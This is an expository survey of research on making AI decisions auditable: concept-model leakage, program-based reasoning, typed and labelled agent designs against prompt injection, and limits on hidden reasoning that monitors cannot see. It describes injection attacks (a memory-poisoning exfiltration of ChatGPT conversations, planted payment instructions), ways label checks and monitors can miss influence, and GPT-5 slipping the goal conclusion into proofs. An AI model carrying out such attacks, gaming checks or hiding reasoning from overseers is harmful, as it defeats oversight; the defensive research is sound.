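### Training the two networks together

Leakage can be much worse when engineers train both networks together, because the first network then learns to pass on whatever helps the second. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this with three independent yes-or-no facts, where the correct answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They gave the model concepts for only two of the facts. Those two determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the answer depends on the third fact, so a model given only the true values of the first two can reach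 at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained soft model exceeded 90% because its scores for the two named facts also carried information about the third.

Chu and colleagues suggested, for CycleGAN, giving the extra information a place of its own. Mahinpei and colleagues added such a place, an unlabeled slot for the missing fact, but the named concepts still leaked and the slot did not reliably hold the fact.

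### Why hard values can still leak

The usual remedy is to round the concept values and train the two networks separately, with the second learning from the correct values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines such a model as leakage-free. In a version of the digit experiment without 3s and 4s, Lockhart and colleagues got 67.3% accuracy with soft values and 50.5%, about chance, with rounded ones.

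Mahinpei and colleagues got a less reassuring result with meaningless concepts. They drew random boundaries through the space of possible images, and each concept was which side of a boundary an image fell on. The second network again had to tell odd digits from even ones, this time for images of 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft values |
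|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The disagreement is partly about what "leakage" means. The correct value of each random concept carries a little information about the image, and a hundred of them together carry a lot. If leakage means only information beyond the correct hard values, this doesn't count. But the bank's auditor wants to know whether the form reveals the district, and accurate answers can do that. Home ownership, driving to work and a recent move may each be weakly related to an applicant's zip code, and answers to ten such questions could narrow it down considerably.

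Information can also pass through wrong answers. Suppose the form asks whether the applicant's employment is stable, and the model answers "no" in borderline cases more often for applicants from 12345. Those applicants still get more refusals, even though the form contains only hard values and the deciding stage may have been trained separately. Training data can introduce such errors. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that concept labels supplied by AI models can differ considerably from experts' labels.

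Hard values also reduce accuracy. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the lower performance of separately trained hard models to the two networks being unable to communicate during training. For the bank, the restriction is meant to prevent that communication. Rounding also discards useful information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one class contained only cases where the concept was impossible to determine. Accuracy on the dataset was 99.7% with soft values and 51.9% with hard values. Adding "unclear" as a third answer would probably recover much of the lost accuracy while adding about 0.6 bits to each field.

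### A defense of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labeling is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. A model that can use only the listed concepts must therefore be inaccurate.

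The main example is a dataset of 200 bird species with only 22 named concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model that also passed on 500 unlabeled numbers identified 73.3%, and it still responded properly when a user corrected a concept. It also seemed to use the named concepts in much the same way as the model without leakage. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species.

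Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the extra information covers what the concepts omit and stays separate from the part that changes when a user corrects a concept. Some leaky models don't meet this condition and almost stop responding to corrections. In the experiments, this problem largely disappeared when the models were trained to give the right answer with all the named concepts set to their correct values.

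The argument is convincing for bird identification, where a better answer is worth having even if the explanation leaves out an unnamed feature of the wing. In a loan decision, however, the unlabeled numbers could encode the applicant's zip code, and testing whether the model responds to income doesn't show whether it also responds to zip code. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may learn unfair shortcuts from such information, but sets the problem aside because it affects neural networks in general.

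The loss of accuracy still matters to the bank. If the form omits something important, the bank will refuse people who would have repaid and approve people who won't. It can add the missing fact as a named field, or add an "other concerns" field with the options "none", "some" and "serious". The "other concerns" field is a deliberate leak of at most 1.6 bits, and the auditor would know where to look for it.

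### Reasoning written as a program

A program can express much more than a form and still have an exact meaning. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a question into a program, and an ordinary interpreter or solver runs the program to get the answer. In one question, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house and Royce takes 40 minutes more than twice as long. With ordinary written reasoning, the model answered 120 minutes. When it wrote the calculation as a program, the interpreter returned the correct time for Royce, 280 minutes.

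The program then fully determines the answer. The deciding stage has no hidden states or sampling, so running the same program again gives the same answer. The bank must still isolate the interpreter, because an ordinary Python program can open files, and one that opened the application would restore the direct route.

Lyu and colleagues compared programs with ordinary written reasoning on ten question sets, using Codex, a long-outdated OpenAI model, and found that programs did better on nine. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 72.3% on arithmetic word problems and from 48.5% to 58.9% on questions about family relationships. When the model had to predict the program's output itself, its accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell by 50.8 percentage points. Much of the benefit therefore came from the interpreter doing the calculations. Current models make far fewer arithmetic errors and would probably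 gain less.

The exception was StrategyQA, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 63.0%. It contains questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which depend more on knowing facts than on combining them. The programming language was also a poor match for the model, and 29% of the errors that Lyu and colleagues examined were mistakes in syntax.

For the bank, the model might write this program:

```
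income = 31000
debts = 12000
# Refuse if the margin is too small
required_margin = 20000
approve = income - debts > required_margin
```

The program refuses the loan, and the reason is easy to see. Because each line has a fixed meaning, the bank could also use checks like Denning's to reject any program that reads the zip code. But the model's input included the zip code when it chose 20,000, and it might have written 15,000 for an applicant from another district. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the program's execution and that the translation remains opaque. The auditor must also read the code, because the interpreter ignores comments and the method doesn't require them to match the code.

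The bank could fix the required margin and the formula in advance and let the model supply only the income and debts. The model could then no longer choose the margin, but it would be filling in a form with two fields again instead of writing a program.

### Errors in translation

Later work has focused on the translation, since a solver's answer can only be as correct as the program it receives. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026, *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate logic puzzles into Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. When each model wrote the translation and the proof together, it got 85–87% of one set of puzzles right, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. When the models wrote the translation first and the proof in a second step that was not supposed to change it, accuracy fell to between 59% and 76% across two sets of puzzles.

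In the second step, GPT-5 added assumptions that were not in the translation in 107 cases across 909 runs. Most often, the added assumption was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. Software can catch this by comparing the two versions. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the translation, but sometimes made mistakes in the translation itself. In one of the single-step runs, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, so its proof was valid but was about something else. The model that Kim and colleagues used to check translations missed the error.

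Legal text fits this method badly because its meaning depends on unstated assumptions. One confidentiality agreement limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer may assume that the agreement itself states this purpose, but a solver can't conclude that unless someone adds the assumption. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on contract questions, judging answers by strict logical standards. Translating the text and then running a solver gave scores of 42% to 75%. Four of the five models did better when they answered the question directly. All five sometimes presented conclusions as the result of formal reasoning they had not done, which is a good reason for the bank's software to run the solver itself.

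*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning (2026)* relaxes the solver's strict logic when translation fails or a question has no unique formal answer. The method can then handle more questions, but strict logic alone no longer determines the answer.

Translating back and forth can reveal some errors. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a legal rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a solver to check whether the two logical versions agree. In two Texas legal codes, rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. The check does not detect a mistake that the model makes in both translations into logic.

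Translation is improving, at least in mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) examined statements that Lean accepted as well formed but two AI judges rejected as unfaithful to the original. For most of the systems tested, the large majority of these rejections were real translation errors, but for two models, only 4 of 54 were. Translating a mathematical statement accurately is still a narrower task than writing a lending rule, where the model also has to choose what the rule should be.

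### Restricted types in AI agents

Agent designers use typed channels to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. One example is the applicant who used the free-text box to tell the bank's model to describe all debts as minor. Jacob and colleagues split the agent into a quarantined agent, which reads the untrusted text but cannot act, and a privileged agent, which acts but never sees that text. The quarantined agent can send the privileged agent only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. Lists of values have a maximum length, because a long list of numbers could spell out an instruction letter by letter.

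The researchers built three agents this way. For a shopping agent, the quarantined agent reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. A calendar agent receives a list of proposed meeting times. A bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug, file numbers and line numbers, along with a repair plan from a planner that never saw the bug report. A judge that did see the report picks the best of three plans, but passes on only the plan's number.

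| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not measurably reduce performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers contain most of what the agent needs. The bug-fixing agent, however, had about a third fewer successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the form leaving out the natural-language explanations in bug reports, which often matter for the repair. Designing that form also took considerable trial and error.

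The zeros mean that none of the planted instructions worked. The design should block any instruction that the permitted types can't express, but untrusted text can still influence the result. A false review can still earn a product a 10, for example, and Jacob and colleagues exclude such misinformation from their guarantee. Similarly, if the bank replaced its free-text box with a choice between "car", "home repairs" and "other", an applicant could no longer instruct the model but could still lie about the purpose of the loan.

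### Expressiveness and assurance

A form with ten yes-or-no fields can be filled in only 1,024 ways, so an auditor can run the deciding stage on every possible form, which is impossible with free text. Alternatively, the bank can replace that stage with a table of 1,024 decisions. The auditor can also count how often each form occurs in two districts, which makes the earlier bound on the difference in refusal rates usable. Each additional yes-or-no field doubles the number of possible forms. Twenty fields give about a million, which software can still check, and 30 give about a billion.

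But a form can record only what its designers anticipated. Suppose an applicant's income for the year looks low because she returned from parental leave in November. The form's ten fields may have no place for this. A written trace could explain it, and a program could calculate a full year's salary from her last two payslips. If the model writes the program, though, the auditor has to judge whether the adjustment is reasonable and whether the model would have made it for someone in another district.

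The choice of questions matters as much as their number. A second reader can check "missed a payment in the past year" against the application, but "employment is stable" leaves the model to decide what counts as stable. The bank could replace that field with "same employer for two years" and "permanent contract". The model would then have less room to treat applicants differently by district, but the bank would have to write more of its lending policy itself. An applicant who changed jobs last month for a better salary would also look like a worse risk.

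## Tracking labels through agents and their memory

A form works well for a decision the bank makes thousands of times in the same way, but less well for an AI agent. Suppose the bank's loan officers use an agent that reads their email, opens attachments, looks up accounts, and sends replies and payments. Nobody can design a form for every step in advance, but the bank's software can record where each piece of data came from and check that record before the agent acts.

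Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why training the model to be careful is not enough. If a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can look for the other 1%, and nobody can prove that the model will always refuse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The same check then applies whether a forbidden action results from an attack, a mistake or the model's own objectives.

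### One label for the whole context

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give every message in an agent's conversation a label with two parts. One part lists who may read the message, and the other marks it as trusted or untrusted. When the model replies, the software gives the reply the join of the labels of everything in the model's context. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a reply that the model wrote after seeing both. If even one message in the context is untrusted, the reply is untrusted too.

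This rule is sound for the same reason that a fresh context works. If everything in the context is trusted, changing untrusted data elsewhere can't change the distribution of replies. Within the context, the rule assumes that every input affected the reply. But the software has to label its own choices about what goes into the context, or it will repeat the mistake in Fenton's program.

For a single call, the assumption is usually right. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied calls to language models in 2,103 families of open-source code repositories and found that only 12–14% of the values that programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output.

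Labels accumulate because each reply joins the conversation and passes its label on to every later reply, a problem security researchers call label creep. Once the agent has read one stranger's email, everything it does later in that conversation is untrusted, even a payment that the loan officer requested before the email arrived.

### A planner and a quarantined reader

One way to limit label creep is to keep untrusted text out of the main conversation. In Willison's dual-LLM pattern, a quarantined reader that can't take actions processes this text, and a separate planner acts. This is similar to the two-agent design of Jacob and colleagues, except that the reader may return free text as long as the planner doesn't read it.

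Suppose a loan officer asks the agent to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to her colleague Maria. Costa and colleagues work through a task like this one:

1. The planner requests the three emails. The software stores their text in a variable called `emails`, labels it untrusted, and tells the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the reader to summarize `emails`. The software stores the result in `summary`, which is also untrusted.
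3. The planner tells the messaging tool to send `summary` to Maria. The software replaces the name with the text as it sends the message.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the officer's mail to a stranger, the reader might try to obey, but it cannot send anything. The planner never received the instruction, so it sends one message to Maria whatever the emails contain.

The content of that message has no such protection. For example, an email could persuade the reader to write an empty summary. The bank could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but then the agent could never send a summary of a stranger's email.

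### FIDES and tasks that depend on the data

Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the untrusted text. If the officer says, "Put a meeting in my calendar if anyone has asked for one," the planner has to know whether anyone has.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, handles this with types. The planner queries the reader for a yes or no and receives the answer. The label records the value's type as well as its source, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. The emails can then influence the planner's choice by at most one bit. If the answer is yes, the reader extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without being shown to the planner.

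FIDES hides a value only when showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive, so the planner can still see a trusted date or amount in a record whose other fields are untrusted.

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee than noninterference. Explicit secrecy means that along any fixed sequence of steps, secret data cannot change public data. It doesn't cover which sequence the agent takes, so someone who sees the agent's tool calls may still learn something about a secret. They accept this because noninterference would in effect prohibit calling any tool that might write public data after one that might have read secret data. They also assume that the model is deterministic.

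They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

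The second row shows the loss from label creep. FIDES recovers part of it, but the unprotected agent still completes far more tasks in every setting. Some of the remaining failures are intentional, since many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names. With o1, a stronger but also old model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so current models would probably lose fewer tasks.

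Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against the basic agent without checks and never against FIDES with them. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers inspected and ruled out.) However, Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targets it. A bank using such an agent wouldn't have a list of future attacks, and label checks can't protect it from instructions planted in a field that it wrongly trusts.

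### CaMeL's programs and policies

CaMeL, also from 2025, uses the same two roles, but its planner writes a complete Python program from the user's request before the agent reads any data. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy. The payment tool, for example, might require that the account number come from a trusted source. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) notes that such policies can express more than a simple ordering of labels, but the protection then depends on someone having written each policy correctly.

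CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to the one for FIDES, and its designers call formalization important future work. Besides the skipped assignment and the untracked retry loop described earlier, Garby and colleagues found another flaw that a proof would have had to address. Inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text made the value trusted, so an attacker's account number could lose its label by becoming part of a sentence.

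### LLMBDA's labelled conversations

Garby and colleagues designed LLMBDA so that one theorem covers every program in the language, including programs a model writes while the agent runs. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model.

A program can fork a conversation, which creates a temporary copy to work in and later discard, or clear a conversation, which empties it. A quarantined reader is a short function that forks the conversation, clears the copy, sends the email to the model and keeps the reply. The reply is untrusted, but the main conversation keeps its label because it never contained the email. If the reply is a program, LLMBDA runs it under the label of the conversation that produced it, so untrusted code can produce only untrusted results.

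The theorem is a probabilistic form of noninterference that allows for runs that never finish. It compares two runs that differ only in data hidden from an observer. It requires that there be a single distribution that gives every visible result at least as high a probability as either run does.

For example, suppose a program approves a loan 60% of the time, refuses it 30% and never finishes 10%. With a different secret, the figures are 50%, 40% and 10%. A distribution with 60% approvals and 40% refusals covers both, so the theorem permits this difference. If both runs always finished, with approval rates of 60% and 50%, a distribution covering both would need at least 60% approvals and 50% refusals, which add up to more than 100%. For programs that always finish, the two distributions must therefore be identical.

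The proof uses an imaginary interpreter. As soon as a computation's label becomes hidden from the observer, this interpreter skips the computation and substitutes an empty value. Because it ignores hidden data, it gives the same distribution for both runs. It also reaches each visible result at least as often as the real interpreter does, so its distribution is the one the theorem requires.

Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean and wrote the interpreter in Lean too, so the theorems apply to the program that actually calls the model. They assume that each reply depends only on the conversation so far and on fresh randomness. A model provider that carried hidden information from one conversation into another would violate this assumption.

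### Endorsement in one dimension

Strict labels would still block many ordinary tasks, so LLMBDA lets a program endorse an untrusted value, which relabels it as trusted. Suppose the bank's agent sorts an email into one of eight categories and puts the category in the subject line of its reply, but the email tool accepts only trusted text there. The program can check that the reader's answer is one of the eight categories and then endorse it. Whoever wrote the email can pass at most three bits of information by influencing which category appears, but can't put their own words in the subject line.

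Endorsement changes only the part of the label that records trust. If the email was also secret, the category becomes trusted but stays secret. Garby and colleagues prove that the guarantee for secrets holds however endorsement is used and whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses.

This doesn't help much with the bank's main problem, which concerns integrity, because that is the side on which endorsement weakens the guarantee.

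To test the language, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori. Its planner tries out and corrects its program on made-up data, where error messages can't contain anything from outside, before the program runs on the real accounts. The planner may include endorsements, but must write them before the program reads any real data.

They ran Randori and CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The table shows how many of 48 attack-free runs each agent completed with each of the two models on which they tested both.

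| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | 18 |
| Randori, labels enforced | 36 | 31 |
| Randori, labels enforced, no endorsement | not tested | 26 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks. With only 16 different tasks, the 95% intervals extend about 20 points or more in each direction, so small differences in the table mean little. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so its better results don't show that a proof makes an agent more useful. Endorsement seems to account for some of the advantage, and the shorter list of policies may account for more of it.

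Across three models and 1,296 attacked runs, Randori resisted all but two attacks. Both successful attacks involved GPT-5.2 and the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the planner had endorsed whatever the file might contain. Without endorsement, the labels block both the attack and the user's task.

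Most of the 1,296 runs provide little evidence about labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the planner's program would not normally contain the action the attacker needs, so separating the planner from the data is generally enough to stop the attack. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both successes.

The separation can fail even in the easier group, as it did in two attacks that succeeded against CaMeL with its policies off. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so whoever controlled the file could choose which tool to run.

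### Memory that keeps its labels

An agent that stores information between conversations must also store that information's labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the feature that stores facts about the user. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. The app treated the planted instructions like the user's own preferences, even though they came from an outside source.

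SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, stores each result as a value, its label, and a description for the planner. The description gives the value's format, purpose, and meaning, and the request that produced it.

In one example, a user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme, and on Tuesday asks it to pay that invoice. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. Tuesday's planner receives only the description, which Monday's planner wrote before any tool had run, so the hidden instruction can't be in it. Tuesday's planner then writes a complete plan that retrieves the invoice and pays it.

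Before running the plan, SPA computes the label of every value step by step. The invoice gets back the untrusted label it had on Monday. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA refuses the whole plan. It still refuses if the plan has the quarantined reader extract or summarize the account number, because the result inherits the invoice's label.

SPA also refuses a payment inside a branch whose condition depends on untrusted data, and it checks both branches, as Denning and Denning's compiler did. The planner can't revise a refused plan, since repeated attempts could help it find a way around the check. When text for the user contains forbidden items, SPA removes them and shows the rest.

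A small amount of untrusted influence can still reach the planner. SPA stores results only after a successful run, so an invoice that made Monday's run fail would determine whether Tuesday's planner found a description of it.

In 949 attacked runs on AgentDojo, four attacks succeeded without label checks and none succeeded with them. In runs without attacks, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The agent ran on a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, but completion fell mainly because SPA refused about half of the plans.

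Girrens and Wang also split the AgentDojo tasks into series of requests that depend on earlier results. With label checks on, later plans retrieved the earlier result about 90% of the time when it was available. The attacks hardly tested the memory, though, because only 0.6% of them succeeded even when planners could read the stored values directly and SPA checked no labels. The argument for labelled memory therefore depends more on the rules than on this experiment.

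The bank would need a way to pay real invoices. Girrens and Wang suggest endorsing a value only after an explicit check. A loan officer could call Acme, confirm the account number and endorse that field, leaving the rest of the invoice untrusted.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

Because joined labels spread so far, some researchers try to estimate which inputs actually influenced an output. NeuroTaint, the log-auditing tool from Cai and colleagues, does this partly by comparing the wording and meaning of an action with earlier sources. It missed 6.5% of flows, and in most of those, repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory had weakened the resemblance to the source.

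Sightline uses the model's attention instead. For each value inserted into a prompt, it measures how much every head attends to that value while the model produces the output. A simple classifier turns these measurements into a score, and Sightline drops the labels of values with low scores.

Xu and colleagues set the cutoff using known examples. From each of many repository families, they take one value that did affect an output, and they rank the scores of these values. With 1,000 families and a target miss rate of 1%, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest score. If new calls come from the same distribution, Sightline misses at most 1% of true influences on average. On four models, it missed about 1% and removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels.

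This reduction is useful, but it can't replace the join in a proof, because Xu and colleagues prove that low attention doesn't rule out influence. In their example, an attention head gives a value a weight of about two billionths, but a different value in the same place would get nearly all the attention and change the output.

A lending model could behave in the same way. One of its heads might ignore the zip code unless it is 12345, in which case the model refuses the loan. For an approved applicant from anywhere else, Sightline would find almost no attention to the zip code, even though the model would have refused the same applicant with zip code 12345. Sightline measures only one run, and no single run can establish noninterference.

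The 1% figure is also an average over ordinary calls, but an attacker can look for unusual ones. Even without an attacker, suppose an agent's work involves 100 true influences and each has an independent 1% chance of being missed. The agent then loses at least one necessary label 63% of the time, and every later check relies on the wrong label.

Estimates are better suited to investigations. If a payment's label lists forty sources, an auditor could use Sightline or NeuroTaint to decide which to examine first, while the bank's software continues to enforce the full label.

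### What a label tells a monitor

A sound label lists every source that could have influenced an action, but it doesn't show which of them did or what reasons the model had. If the bank gives its model whole applications, every decision's label includes the zip code, whether or not it affected that decision.

A source's absence from the label is more informative. If the zip code is absent and nobody has endorsed anything derived from it, then within the limits of the theorem, the bank has proof that the zip code didn't affect the content of the decision. But to get such a label, the bank has to keep the zip code away from every model call that contributes to the decision.

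If the model has read the zip code, the bank can still endorse the trace before the deciding call. The decision will then have a clean label, but only because the bank chose to trust the trace.

A trusted label doesn't mean that the model reasoned well, either. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which were untrusted, and showed the planner only trusted fields such as amounts and dates. The planner treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for. The label checks correctly allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the planner.

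The same would be true of a planner that had its own reasons for making a payment. If it had read only trusted text, the payment would have a trusted label. A policy could still limit the amount or the recipients, but a monitor would have to look at the planner's reasoning to find out why it was making the payment.

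## Limits on computation that leaves no text

A monitor can examine a planner's reasoning only if the planner writes it down, but a model can also perform calculations in its hidden states (H) that no reader sees.

A weaker kind of guarantee addresses this problem. It lets the application reach the decision by any route but limits how many steps a model can take in a row, each using the previous step's result, without producing readable text. Most current language models already have such a limit because of their design, but some newer designs would remove it.

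### Why long reasoning has to use text

Most language models are transformers, which combine attention with a fixed stack of layers. Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer has to write down part of any sufficiently long chain of reasoning. Within the model, information moves only up the stack and toward later tokens. Layer 40, for example, can use what layer 39 computed at the same position and earlier ones, but it can never use what layer 60 computed. A higher layer's output can reach lower layers only through a token that the model has written.

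Suppose a problem takes 1,000 calculations in a row, and an 80-layer model can do one per layer. The model can do 80 before it reaches the top layer. The key-value cache doesn't extend the chain, because it gives each layer only the results that the layer below computed for earlier tokens. To do the 81st calculation, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and continue from there.

### Counting the steps

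Layers are a rough unit of serial computation, since each one performs many operations in sequence and designers can divide the same work into more or fewer layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations, called gates, that each take at most two numbers. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that don't depend on each other's results can run in parallel, so their depths don't add up.

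For a function f, the definition is

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C),

where C can be any circuit that computes f without being unreasonably large. Without the size restriction, a circuit could contain a giant table of every possible input and its answer, which would make almost any function look shallow.

An engineer then marks the values that people can read, such as the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between marked values.

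Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. This takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies the four results by weights (1 step), adds the four products (2 steps) and replaces a negative total with zero (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
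3. The output multiplies four results by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps). This takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. Adding four numbers takes two steps because the circuit adds two pairs at the same time and then adds the two sums. Adding 1,024 numbers this way takes only ten steps.

The researchers applied this count to Gemma 3, a family of Google language models. In the table, T is the number of tokens in the context, and the last column uses the longest context each model supports.

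| Model | Formula | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the context makes little difference, adding just 20 steps for the largest model.

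These figures are upper bounds and don't measure how much hidden reasoning the models do. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is usually infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one circuit that implements it. They also released software that does this automatically in seconds, though its bounds for the Gemma models are about 28% higher than those they calculated by hand.

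### Designs that remove the limit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare transformers with other designs by how the longest hidden chain grows with the number of layers, L, and the number of tokens, T. The table omits smaller factors and measures chain length in steps of roughly one layer each.

| Design | What passes between tokens without text | Longest hidden chain | With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens |
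|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Results from lower layers | L | 100 |
| Recurrent network | A running state that the model updates at every token | L + T | 10,100 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The final hidden state, which returns to the first layer | L × T | 1,000,000 |
| Black-box memory | Stored numbers that later runs can read and rewrite | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

In continuous latent reasoning, the model uses its last hidden state as the next input instead of choosing a token, so a chain of computation can return to the first layer without leaving any text. A black-box memory can extend that chain from one conversation to the next, because the model can retrieve stored numbers, work on them and store the result. If the memory held readable notes instead, it would not lengthen the hidden part of the chain.

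Recurrence doesn't always require a long chain of serial steps. A running total of 10,000 numbers takes about 10,000 steps if they are added one at a time, but a circuit that adds them in pairs needs only 14. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* applies the same reasoning to Mamba, whose recurrent updates a circuit can combine similarly. Mamba's depth is only moderately greater than a comparable transformer's.

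Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expects depth to grow slowly if developers keep using the ordinary transformer. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth would grow about 22% per year under this pattern, doubling every three to four years.

Developers may have reasons to add layers faster. In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) point out that leading models still have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. Their own small language models kept improving up to 128 layers. They estimate that greater depth makes training 1.6 times as efficient at a small scale, project a factor of 3.1 at a much larger one, and aim for networks with ten million layers. The projection covers a millionfold increase in compute, so it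 is weak evidence. But if it is even roughly right, the limit on depth that helps monitors also makes models more expensive to train.

### Which steps count as text

The result depends heavily on which values an engineer marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this by testing whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those values, or by looking at whether training taught the model to use them as people use language. They acknowledge that both methods involve judgment.

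Redwood Research turns the second approach into rules. A step counts as a break in the hidden chain only if:

- the model first learned to produce its output by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images as well as prose
- virtually every possible output got its meaning from that training, which excludes invented tokens, blends of several tokens and raw hidden states
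- developers haven't altered the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data
- training doesn't adjust the tokens as if they were continuous numbers, the way it adjusts hidden states

Without the third rule, a developer could train one network to translate hidden states into long English passages and another to translate the passages back. The passages might look like ordinary notes, but if the translation lost no information, the system would work just like one that passed on the hidden states directly.

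Text still counts under these rules even if later training makes it illegible. Redwood Research wants a measure that a developer can calculate before training a model, when nobody can know how readable its traces will be. A legibility requirement would also reward developers for training models to write traces that look like clean English, which might make the traces less faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Low depth on this measure therefore means that long reasoning passes through tokens that originally had ordinary meanings, though a monitor may no longer be able to understand them.

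Redwood Research also lets each gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can replace several simpler ones. Its depth bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the 4,490 Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method.

Even then, some comparisons of depth are misleading. For example, 12,200 steps of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth come from a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and has no trained weights. Redwood Research treats this as a flaw in its measure of depth, because such a routine can't carry out a hidden plan.

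The two approaches give different results for DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model that drafts text and refines it over many rounds. Lists of numbers pass from one round to the next along with the tokens. If these lists count as unreadable, the model's depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model. But researchers can restrict what passes between rounds to a few likely tokens without hurting performance. Counting those tokens as readable reduces the ratio to 1.1.

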